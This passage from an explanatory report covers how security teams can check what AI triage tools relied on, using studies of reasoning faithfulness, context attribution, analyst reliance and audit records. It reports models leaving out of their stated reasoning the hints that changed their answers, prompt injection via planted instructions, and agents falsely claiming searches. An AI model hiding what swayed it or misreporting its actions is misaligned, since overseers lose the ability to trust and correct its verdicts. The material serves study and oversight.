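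The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share of any model, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Even the best model left out the reason for its changed answer about one time in ten. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints about what the user believed, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

A ticket can contain such a hint. Suppose a colleague has typed "probably just travelling" into the travelling employee's ticket, and an agent then calls the alert harmless. The agent might discuss the address and the size of the transfer in its reasoning without mentioning the note. To an analyst, this would look like a second opinion, although the agent had only repeated the colleague's guess.

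The exact percentages are uncertain. Software and a panel of three language models decided whether each piece of reasoning acknowledged the hint, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The questions also came from exams, so the rates may not apply to security alerts. A lead of a few points is therefore a poor reason to choose a model for a SOC.

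According to Young, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning is often unfaithful even without artificially planted hints. Young also describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If security tools behave similarly, their reasoning would be more useful for exposing misleading evidence than for showing what a correct verdict was based on.

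The test also can't show that the reasoning is complete. If a model changes its answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is definitely incomplete, but a model that mentions the hint may still have left out something else. Another approach is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning had little influence on it. Young describes earlier work on Claude models that used this approach and found that the effect varied considerably from task to task.

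*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are significantly more likely than other language models to mention the cues that swayed them. This improvement may not continue with every new model. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

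Monitorability and faithfulness don't always go together. A model might write nothing false and still be hard to monitor because it omits the factor that mattered. Incomplete reasoning can also be useful for monitoring if it reliably contains some sign of trouble. For example, a SOC might see in an agent's reasoning that it plans to query a system it shouldn't touch, even if that reasoning doesn't reliably explain the agent's verdicts.

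### Justifications and summaries

An analyst can also ask the model for reasons after it gives a verdict. The model then writes new text, which need not match how it reached the verdict. With only the alert and its own answer, it can write a good argument for whichever verdict it gave.

Some justifications can't be faithful because of how they were produced. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the researcher planted errors by reversing verdicts, and the rationales supported the reversed verdicts. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one DeepSeek model wrote the one-sided arguments for answers that another had produced. A justification can show that there is a case for the verdict, and an analyst can check the facts it cites. But it isn't evidence of what the model relied on until somebody changes those facts and reruns the model.

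By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages in Young's data acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answer texts that followed them. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. That may be too strong, because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and has to leave most of it out. A keyword count can also mistake any mention of a hint for an admission that it mattered. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

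This gap matters because many users never see the model's raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary of it. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models show a commentary that is also separate from the raw reasoning.

If a summary doesn't mention the colleague's note, either the raw reasoning left it out or the summary dropped it, and a customer who sees only the summary can't tell which. Results such as Young's come from models that reveal their reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the text that users of a closed model see. If a SOC buys its AI from one of these companies, the "reasoning" the tool shows may be shorter and less tested than that word suggests.

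### Is the cited evidence the reason?

A citation lets readers check a claim against a supporting source, much as the university's screenshots did. But the agent may have reached its verdict for another reason and then attached a log entry that supports it.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to make it. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong. If it misreads a harmless log entry as an attack, no source supports the claim, so a search for support finds nothing. But the misread entry still caused the mistake, and an engineer would want to find it.

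ContextCite looks for causes by context attribution, which means measuring how the model's output depends on each part of the text it was given. The procedure resembles LIME:

1. Divide the material into parts, usually sentences. For an alert these might be individual log entries, search results and notes.
2. Choose a random selection of parts, delete the rest, and calculate how probable the model's original statement would be given only what remains. Repeat this with different selections, 32 times or more.
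3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the probability from which parts were present. The weight of each part is its attribution score.

If p is the probability of the original statement, and vᵢ is 1 when part i is present and 0 when it isn't, the sum has the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the logarithm turns it into a number of any size, which suits a sum better. The fitting method also pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few parts. The method therefore needs few trials. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

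For the travelling employee, suppose the verdict "an attacker probably controls this account" has a probability of 90% with the VPN log and 40% without it, whatever else is present. The log's weight would be about 2.6. If the colleague's note had the largest weight instead, the analyst would know not to treat the verdict as independent of the colleague.

The researchers tested ContextCite by deleting the parts it ranked highest and by checking whether its scores predicted the effect of deleting random parts. They used two small open-weight models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. Even with only 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including measuring how similar each source was to the statement. These tests check faithfulness directly, but they used older models and no security data.

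One result on prompt injection is especially relevant to a SOC. In this attack, someone who controls part of what the agent reads, such as a web page or a file name, plants an instruction there. In two sets of experiments, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. The experiments covered only successful attacks on small models, and an attacker who knows about the method might spread an instruction over several parts. Still, the agent's own citations wouldn't have revealed the instruction, since nothing would lead a hijacked agent to cite it.

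The method can also help find statements the model made up. If no part of the material has much influence on a statement, the model must have got it from its training or invented it. The method might have exposed the web address that the university's agent invented, but that address resembled the real ones in the alert, so the method might have attributed some influence to them.

A weighted sum has the same difficulty with combinations as SHAP. If the verdict requires both the failed logins and the new address, the scores won't show that neither is enough alone. Explanations of an agent's verdict have a further limit because the agent selected much of the evidence itself. Deleting a finished search result shows whether the final sentence depended on it, but not why the agent ran that search or what it would have looked up otherwise. To learn that, somebody would have to rerun the investigation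 from the point where the evidence changed.

### What can the inside of a model reveal?

All of these tests work from outside the model, except for the methods with internal access in the 2019 comparison. For a small neural network, that access clearly helps. IG starts from a neutral input, such as all zeros, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature at each step. It needs no random sampling, so it gives the same answer every time, and removing the features it ranked highest usually had a large effect. However, it only identifies which inputs moved a particular score, compared with a neutral input that somebody had to choose.

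It is much harder to tell what a language model relied on. One place to look is attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried using average attention as an attribution score. It came close to ContextCite on one model and did badly on the other, so a high weight isn't dependable evidence that the model used a passage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead treats the effect of deleting a source as the standard and uses attention to predict that effect with less computation.

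Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to read information from a model's internal activity. Young mentions probes that look for signs of whether an answer is correct when the stated reasoning contains none. A probe on a SOC agent might detect the colleague's note in the model's internal activity even if the note had no effect on the verdict. To show that the note mattered, a researcher would have to apply the basic test inside the model, by changing that activity and seeing whether the verdict changed.

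Internal methods can currently support fairly narrow claims about a single output, for example that a verdict was sensitive to a certain log entry. They don't fully explain why a large language model classified an alert as malicious. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it describes the entire model. A simple hand-written rule meets that standard, so a SOC can avoid the problem by using such a rule or a small decision tree where one works well enough.

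A SOC that uses a closed model through a provider can't apply internal methods, because the parameters and internal activity stay on the provider's computers. ContextCite doesn't need that access, but it does need the probability of the original statement after each deletion, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply. A SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has access to both the model's internals and these probabilities.

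As a workaround for smaller detectors, Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a copy on the closed model's answers and inspecting the copy. The copies shared about 70% of the original's ten most important features for an Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector, which was better than explaining the original from outside. The approach assumes unlimited queries, and no SOC could copy a frontier language model this way.

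An engineer can still do a rougher version of the basic test on the closed model by running the travelling employee's ticket twenty times with the colleague's note and twenty times without it. Repetition is necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model calls the alert harmless 18 times with the note and 7 times without, the note strongly affects the result, whether or not the stated reasoning mentions it. Nobody will do this for every alert, but it is feasible for a disputed case or a monthly sample. If the product doesn't let the customer change the evidence and rerun the case, only the vendor can do the test.

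## Can anyone tell how much the AI changed the decision?

Even if the engineer's tests proved which inputs produced the 90% score for the travelling employee's account, the company still wouldn't know whether the score changed what the analyst did. That depends on what the analyst would have done without the AI, which studying the model can't reveal.

### How far advice moves a person

Psychologists had a way of measuring the influence of human advisers long before AI tools gave advice. In the usual experiment, which *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes, a person estimates an unknown quantity, receives somebody else's estimate, and then gives a final one. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), the most common measure of how much the advice mattered is the weight on advice:

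weight on advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement).

Suppose an analyst first puts the chance that an intruder controls an account at 0.30. The AI's estimate is 0.90, and the analyst ends at 0.75. The analyst has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.60, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This weight ranges from 0, if the analyst ignored the advice, to 1, if the analyst adopted it completely.

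A weight of 0.75 would be high compared with the early research. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. However, an average weight can hide differences in how people use advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies and found that the weights in each formed three clusters, with evidence that some people choose one of the two estimates while others average them. A team with an average weight of 0.5 might therefore consist mostly of people who either ignore the AI or copy it.

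The weight measures a change of opinion, which may not change the decision. If the SOC disables accounts above a probability of 50%, the move from 0.30 to 0.75 caused the employee's account to be disabled. If it escalates alerts above 9%, as in the earlier example of unequal costs, the analyst would have escalated at 0.30 anyway.

The formula also needs a judgement that the analyst made before seeing the AI's. The university's analysts could see the agent's draft first, so nobody can calculate a weight for them. Asking analysts to record their own judgement first would only partly solve this, because the agent also gathered the evidence. An analyst who reads that evidence and writes down 0.30 has already had help from the AI, so the weight would measure only the effect of the AI's verdict.

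Even when an analyst records a first judgement, some doubt remains about how much the AI changed the decision. People sometimes change their minds because they look at a case twice, but the formula counts the whole change as an effect of the advice. When the AI's estimate equals the analyst's first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, although the analyst may have stopped investigating because the AI agreed.

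### Two analysts with the same weight

A high weight is good if the AI was right and bad if it was wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by splitting the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer differ. They then calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
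- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the weight on advice is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer and 0 otherwise. Two analysts who each disagree with the AI on 100 alerts can have the same average weight but very different results.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
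|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (80 alerts) | 60 | 72 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (20 alerts) | 15 | 3 |
| Average weight on advice | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 85% |
| Correct final verdicts | 65 | 89 |

Analyst A switches to the AI's answer three times in four whether the AI is right or wrong, which shows that Analyst A, unlike Analyst B, can't tell good advice from bad.

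Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with this explanation and 29.6% without it, while relative self-reliance was 69.5% with it and 71.9% without it. The researchers conclude that explanations helped people accept good advice and had no significant effect on how often they resisted bad advice.

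They also read the 71.9% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice, but their own figures contradict this. Those people switched in 29.6% of cases when the advice was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, a gap of 1.5 points, so they were reluctant to switch in either case. With explanations, the gap was about 8 points.

Other experiments show why a single score isn't enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

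These rates are hard to measure in a SOC because somebody has to establish which verdicts were right. Wrong advice may also be rare. A tool that errs on one alert in fifty makes about 20 errors in 1,000 alerts, and relative self-reliance counts only the errors where the analyst's first answer was right.

Schemmer and colleagues also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is a serious omission for missed attacks. Neither rate would include the case of an analyst who suspects that an alert is harmless, stops looking after reading that the AI agrees, and misses an attack that another five minutes would have uncovered.

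### Can the analyst say?

Asking the analyst is the easiest way to find out, but people's opinion of an AI is only a rough guide to how much they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about their trust in an AI system with how often they took its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people took the advice. One participant explained why they checked the evidence: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

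*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, separate from the trust people feel. A person may accept advice they don't much trust because it saves time. An analyst at the end of a night shift could follow the tool on every ticket and still truthfully report distrusting it.

Asking analysts about one decision might work better than a general questionnaire, but it assumes that they can explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study of whether analysts can explain their triage decisions. It had four participants. They ran their own study with 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. Hilti, a construction tool maker, funded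 part of the research.

The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases, based on alarms from their own SOC that were weeks old. They used their normal tools and could check the database that lists what each machine is for. They were not allowed to use AI, which their SOC didn't use anyway. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. Three researchers then judged whether the explanation identified the actual cause or would at least be useful to another analyst.

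| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script (real) | 10 | 4 |

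The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. They gave explanations for 57 of those decisions, and 39% of these matched the true cause. (That is 22 explanations. The paper's breakdown by case adds up to 23, which makes no practical difference.)

The invalid explanations were often true but uninformative. One analyst wrote that the security software had recognised the script as malicious, which could be said of any alarm the software raises. Others copied the alert's name. The analyst who finished first, after 18 minutes, was very confident and wrote "action was prevented, it is OK". Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who would explain well. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database.

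Moosmann and colleagues argue that intuition guided most of the correct decisions. That would explain how 11 people recognised the developers' traffic as harmless when only one could account for it. But the researchers concede that analysts may have known the cause and expressed it badly, since they had little practice at writing such explanations and only about five minutes per case. The 83% score is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. The right answer to the connectivity case is also uncertain, since the paper counts it as a false alarm but calls it a true one in a footnote.

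Nobody in the study used AI, so it provides no evidence about how much AI influences analysts or whether AI improves or worsens their explanations. It does provide a baseline for analysts working without AI. If a SOC adopts an AI tool and then finds that its analysts can't explain their decisions, it shouldn't assume that the tool caused the problem.

It also indirectly weakens the case for relying on an analyst's account. The researchers asked what had caused the alarm, not what had caused the decision. An analyst could be wrong about the alarm and still be right about their own reasons ("it looked like the traffic I see every day"). But an analyst who can't point to the evidence for a decision made minutes earlier may also struggle to say, three months later, whether a 90% score influenced it.

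### Comparing alerts with and without AI

The AI's effect on the decision about the travelling employee's account is the difference between Y₁, the analyst's decision with the AI's score, and Y₀, the decision without it. The analyst either saw the score or didn't, so nobody can observe both decisions.

The average effect over many cases is easier to measure. A SOC can choose at random which alerts come with AI assistance. The two groups of alerts then differ only by chance in everything else, such as severity, so a large difference in decisions is probably due to the AI.

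Suppose analysts disable the account in 60% of alerts with AI assistance and 45% without it. On average, the AI raises the rate by 15 percentage points. A SOC would need about 170 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and roughly 1,600 in each group for a difference of five points.

The same figures put limits on how often the AI was decisive. Of every 100 assisted alerts, 60 end with a disabled account. Without the AI, 45 would have ended that way, so the AI caused at least 15 of the 60. It could have caused as many as 55, if it also kept open 40 other accounts that analysts would have disabled on their own. If the company knows only these averages, it can tell the travelling employee only that the probability that the AI was decisive is between 25% and 92%.

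Sometimes the limits are tighter. In Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Taking those percentages at face value, at most 17 of every 46 misses would have happened without the agent, so it was decisive in at least 29 of them, or 63%. This figure includes the effect of the order in which analysts saw the emails, and we can't tell from it which misses the agent caused.

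The other large trial is *Beyond the Hype*, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, announced jointly with Dropzone AI. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either by hand or with Dropzone's product. The assisted group was 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

The accuracy results are less clear. The association's press release reports that the assisted group's accuracy was 22% higher on one alert and 29% higher on the other. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 97% against 86% on one alert and 85% against 81% on the other, relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different scores, but neither explains the difference. Neither reports what analysts did when the tool was wrong.

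Virtualization Review also notes that both groups were about equally confident, and takes this as a sign that the assisted analysts didn't over-rely on the tool. But confidence can't show that, because people who accept a wrong answer may be just as confident as people who worked out the right one.

Both trials have a sponsor with a product to sell. Microsoft tested its own agent, and one of its employees wrote the paper. Dropzone AI supported the other trial and is a corporate member of the association, which says the company had no influence on the content. A sponsor chooses which tasks to test and whether to include the tool's mistakes. Sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong, and the most worrying figure in either trial, the 46%, comes from Microsoft.

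The comparison is weaker without random assignment. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) measured the change in how quickly organisations resolved incidents after adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot, and compared it with the trend at organisations that hadn't adopted it. They acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. An organisation that buys an AI tool may be hiring analysts or rewriting its procedures at the same time.

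A SOC could run a small trial that delays the AI's help only briefly. On a random tenth of low-risk alerts, the software could hide the AI's verdict until the analyst had entered one, and then reveal it. The SOC could compare the analysts' first verdicts on these alerts with their verdicts on the other nine tenths, where they saw the AI's verdict from the start. Any changes after the reveal would provide the data for calculating the weight on advice and, once somebody had established the correct verdicts, the two reliance rates. Analysts would still bring habits they had learned from the AI on other alerts, so the trial would measure the effect of seeing one more AI verdict, not the overall effect of having the tool.

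### Alerts that no analyst opens

All of these measures depend on a person making a decision. When AI closes an alert by itself, it fully determines the outcome, and there is no human judgement to compare with its output.

AI may have its largest effect by removing emails before analysts see them. When Bono ran the phishing trial, Microsoft's product already closed the emails it judged harmless, so analysts never saw them. Bono estimates that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Removing the emails judged harmless accounts for 83% of that gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%, so a SOC that examined only how analysts respond to verdicts would miss most of the estimated gain.

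Ranking can have a similar effect without closing anything. A third group in the trial, 59 analysts, worked through a queue that put the emails the agent had classified as malicious first, and they didn't know an AI had sorted it. If asked what part AI played in their decisions, they would honestly have answered "none". Everyone in the trial had to finish the queue, but in a SOC where nearly half the alerts go uninvestigated, ranking an alert low may have the same result as closing it.

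The obvious safeguard is to have analysts review a random sample of what the AI closed. Suppose it closes 10,000 alerts in a month, and analysts check 300 of them and find no missed attacks. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1%, or 100 missed attacks among the 10,000 closures. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean reviews, so lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean reviews.

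The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack. If they see the AI's "harmless" verdict and catch only 54% of its mistakes, as in the phishing trial, the limit rises from 100 to about 185. If they don't see the verdict and catch 83%, as the control group did, the limit is about 120. Hiding the verdict takes no extra work and makes the same 300 reviews considerably more informative.

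A more serious problem with random sampling is that it will probably miss attacks when they are very rare. In the SOC where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, 10,000 alerts would contain roughly one, and a random sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of not including it. The sample can rule out a large number of missed attacks, but it can't distinguish a good tool from one that closes every alert.

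To do that, a SOC could plant simulated attacks, which red teamers already know how to produce. If the AI wrongly closes none of 60, the same approximation gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of such attacks it misses. The SOC most wants to know this share, although the test doesn't cover attacks nobody thought to simulate. The SOC could also move a few randomly chosen alerts that the AI ranks low to the front of the queue, without telling the analyst which they are.

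### Chains of tools

An AI's verdict may depend on another tool. For example, a scanner might report that a piece of code is safe, and a language model might repeat this in its assessment. An analyst who closes the case because the scanner and the model agree might be relying on only one independent opinion.

*Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study, measured the first link in such a chain by testing how notes from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, affect a language model's judgement. The researchers asked models whether C and C++ functions were safe, using a vulnerable and a repaired version of each. Some functions came with analyser notes, which the researchers varied while keeping the code the same. The notes were accurate, falsely claimed that a safety check existed, or falsely warned that one was missing. The researchers ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

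False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and deepseek-chat cleared more of the repaired functions with them (79%) than with true notes (67%). After a false alarm about a missing check, the model usually looked for the check and found it, but after a false assurance it more often repeated the claim without looking.

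The models could have caught most of the false assurances. When the researchers explicitly asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This resembles the phishing trial, where analysts deferred mainly to "harmless" verdicts.

Accuracy alone can hide this influence. False assurances at first seemed not to affect Alibaba's qwen-plus, largely because it called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. On a different set of functions, its accuracy fell 11 points. The researchers therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards the conclusion in the note. On average across seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

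Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new ones was small and could have been chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then judged the function with the refuted notes marked as refuted. On unseen functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

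The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and the models saw each function in isolation, so the percentages may not apply to commercial scanners or to SOC alerts. But a SOC can estimate how much a scanner influenced a particular verdict by rerunning the ticket with and without the scanner's result, as it can with the colleague's note. This test doesn't work on the analyst at the end of the chain, who would remember the first version of the ticket when reading the second.

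## What must be recorded, and who may read the record?

A SOC can rerun a ticket without the scanner's result only if it has kept everything else the model received. To calculate how much weight an analyst gave to advice, it needs the analyst's first and last judgements. A filed report, which gives a conclusion and some supporting evidence, may contain none of this.

### Ten fields

A good decision record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the AI contributed. Ten fields cover most of the questions that person would ask.

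| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved | What information did the AI have, and what did it lack? |
| Model and version | Which system produced the output? |
| Instructions | What had people told the model to do, including any lessons from earlier feedback? |
| Tool calls and raw results | Did the AI run the searches it describes, and what came back? |
| Output and stated uncertainty | What did the AI conclude or recommend, and with what confidence? |
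| What the analyst saw, and when | Could the output have influenced the decision? |
| Edits | Which parts did the analyst keep, change or delete? |
| Approval | Who authorised the action, or which rule allowed it without a person? |
| Action | What happened to the account or machine, and when? |
| Later correction | Did the decision turn out to be wrong, and how did anyone find out? |

The record needs both the AI's draft and the version the analyst filed, because analysts sometimes delete a statement of uncertainty before filing. When no person took part, as when an AI closes an alert by itself, the record also needs an explicit entry that no analyst saw the alert, because an empty field could also mean that the logging failed.

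The field recording what the analyst saw is the hardest to fill. Software can log that somebody opened a summary at 22:14 and which sections they expanded, but not whether they read any of it.

### The travelling employee's record

Here is what the company might have on file about the travelling employee, again with invented details.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Detection rule | Opened an alert: five failed VPN logins, then a success from a new address |
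| 22:11 | Agent software | Started model version 4.2 with instruction set 17. Connected: VPN log, network records. Not connected: travel bookings |
| 22:12 | VPN log | Returned the account's logins for the past 90 days (attached). The Lisbon address appears only tonight |
| 22:13 | Network records | Returned a 4-gigabyte transfer from the file server, begun at 22:09 and still running (attached) |
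| 22:14 | Agent | Gave a 90% probability that an attacker controls the account and recommended disabling it (full text attached) |
| 22:14 | Interface | Analyst A opened the summary but not the attachments |
| 22:15 | Analyst A | Approved the recommendation without edits. Reason: "transfer still running" |
| 22:15 | Sign-in system | Disabled the account |
| 08:40 | Analyst B | Confirmed the employee's identity by phone and found the hotel booking. Changed the verdict to false alarm and restored the account |

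An investigator can see from this that the agent had no travel data, that its search covered 90 days, and that Analyst A approved the action within about a minute. It is still unclear whether the AI changed the decision. Analyst A cited the transfer as a reason and did not mention the 90% score, but learned about the transfer from the agent's summary. The evidence in that summary may have strongly influenced the decision even if the score did not.

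Analyst B's correction is a new entry and doesn't replace the old verdict. If Analyst B had overwritten "attacker" with "false alarm", the record would show an analyst disabling an account for no apparent reason, and the agent's mistake would be missing from its statistics.

### Audit trails and decision provenance

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that covers a language model's whole life, from its training data to incidents after release. Every entry includes an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and free-form details. Human decisions get their own entries, which also give an owner, a reason and any limits. These decisions can be approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose)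 or attestations, such as a statement that testing is complete.

The design is better at showing which version was running that night, and who allowed it, than at showing why one analyst disabled one account. In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital assistant drafts notes of patients' visits, and follow-ups to abnormal test results start coming late. Ojewale and colleagues write that investigators would need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. But the records they later list for this scenario show whether the hospital required clinicians to review drafts, not whether they did. They recommend linking outputs to the decisions they influence, and the details field could hold those links, but a SOC that adopted the design would have to add records of what analysts saw and changed.

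Research on provenance, meaning where something came from, focuses more on individual decisions. PROV, a widely used vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium, links things (such as a log), activities (such as a search) and the people or software responsible for them. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) applies provenance to research projects where a model's output determines which simulation runs next. The order of tasks doesn't explain why the software chose one task over the alternatives, so Alnasir wants a record of the model and version, the exact input and how software had prepared it, the settings, the stated uncertainty, the decision rule and the resulting action.

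A SOC should copy the decision rule in particular into the record, because a score alone doesn't explain why software did or didn't disable an account automatically. With a score of 90%, the software would disable the account if the threshold were 85%, but not if it were 95%.

Alnasir's list does not include what a person did with the output. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action and on what evidence. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) would also keep the deliberation behind approvals. In the X-ray project, a single scientist guided several agents and presumably had more time to deliberate on each decision than a Tier 1 analyst does.

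*Agent libOS* (2026) contributes a completeness check, which compares a record with a list of what it should contain and identifies whatever is missing. The paper claims only that the links in its record show how entries connect, not that one entry caused another. Ojewale and colleagues say the same about their audit trail. Some guidance for agent developers goes further and calls for a log of how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. But software can't log influence as an event, and measuring it requires rerunning the agent.

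The record can also expose false claims by the model if software other than the agent writes the entries. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts the logging in a layer that passes requests between agents, tools and people. If the model claims to have run a search but didn't, that layer has no entry for it. A SOC that let the agent keep its own log would lose this check.

None of this work shows that reviewers with such a record reach better conclusions than reviewers without one. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how people use audit trails and whether the trails change behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, lists open problems that include ensuring a record is genuine and auditing in a way that respects privacy.

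### What Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike record

According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, an analyst sees the agent's verdict, its confidence, a short explanation and a timeline of the steps it took. If somebody reruns an investigation, the new result appears as a separate entry beside the old one. An administrator must turn on audit logging before the SOC can search for requests that started or retrieved an investigation. The retrieval requests are useful evidence of what an analyst saw and when, although an analyst can retrieve a result without reading it.

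When Google announced the agent in 2025, it promised "a fully transparent audit log" of the agent's evidence, reasoning and decision making. The timeline provides much of this, but "fully transparent" is an overstatement because the reasoning it shows may not be what the model relied on.

The agent also has a usage limit and no waiting list, so it doesn't automatically investigate alerts that arrive once the limit is reached. A SOC therefore has to distinguish alerts the agent cleared from alerts it never examined. Google's *Agentic Automation* describes a status for this, "Not Run". It also explains that the agent's verdict and confidence score can trigger later steps in an automated playbook. Google's *Triage and respond to cases* gives the example of a high-confidence verdict that starts isolating a machine. The isolation may be awaiting approval or already complete when an analyst opens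 the case. The record has to show which, or a reader could mistake an automatic action for an analyst's decision.

TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's announcement gives no detailed criteria for when containing a threat requires human approval. A customer who wants to be able to reconstruct later when approval was required should save each version of its own playbooks.

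Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent is an extended version of the phishing agent in Bono's trial. It marks alerts as real or false and closes the false ones itself. Analysts see the verdict, the main evidence and the steps that led to it, which Microsoft presents as a diagram of expandable cards. An analyst who changes the verdict can enter a reason, which the system keeps for auditing.

For email alerts, the analyst can also turn that reason into a lesson that the agent applies to similar alerts later, so the agent's instructions change over time. Suppose an analyst teaches the agent in March that emails from a certain payroll firm are harmless, and in June the agent clears an email forged to look like one of them. The March lesson might explain the mistake, and a record of only the model version and the email would omit it. A SOC therefore needs to know which lessons were in force when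 the agent reached each verdict.

Microsoft also lets customers run the agent under an existing user account, but recommends creating a separate identity for it. The recommendation is sound, because if the agent ran under an analyst's account, the SOC could find it hard to tell later whether the analyst or the agent had closed an alert.

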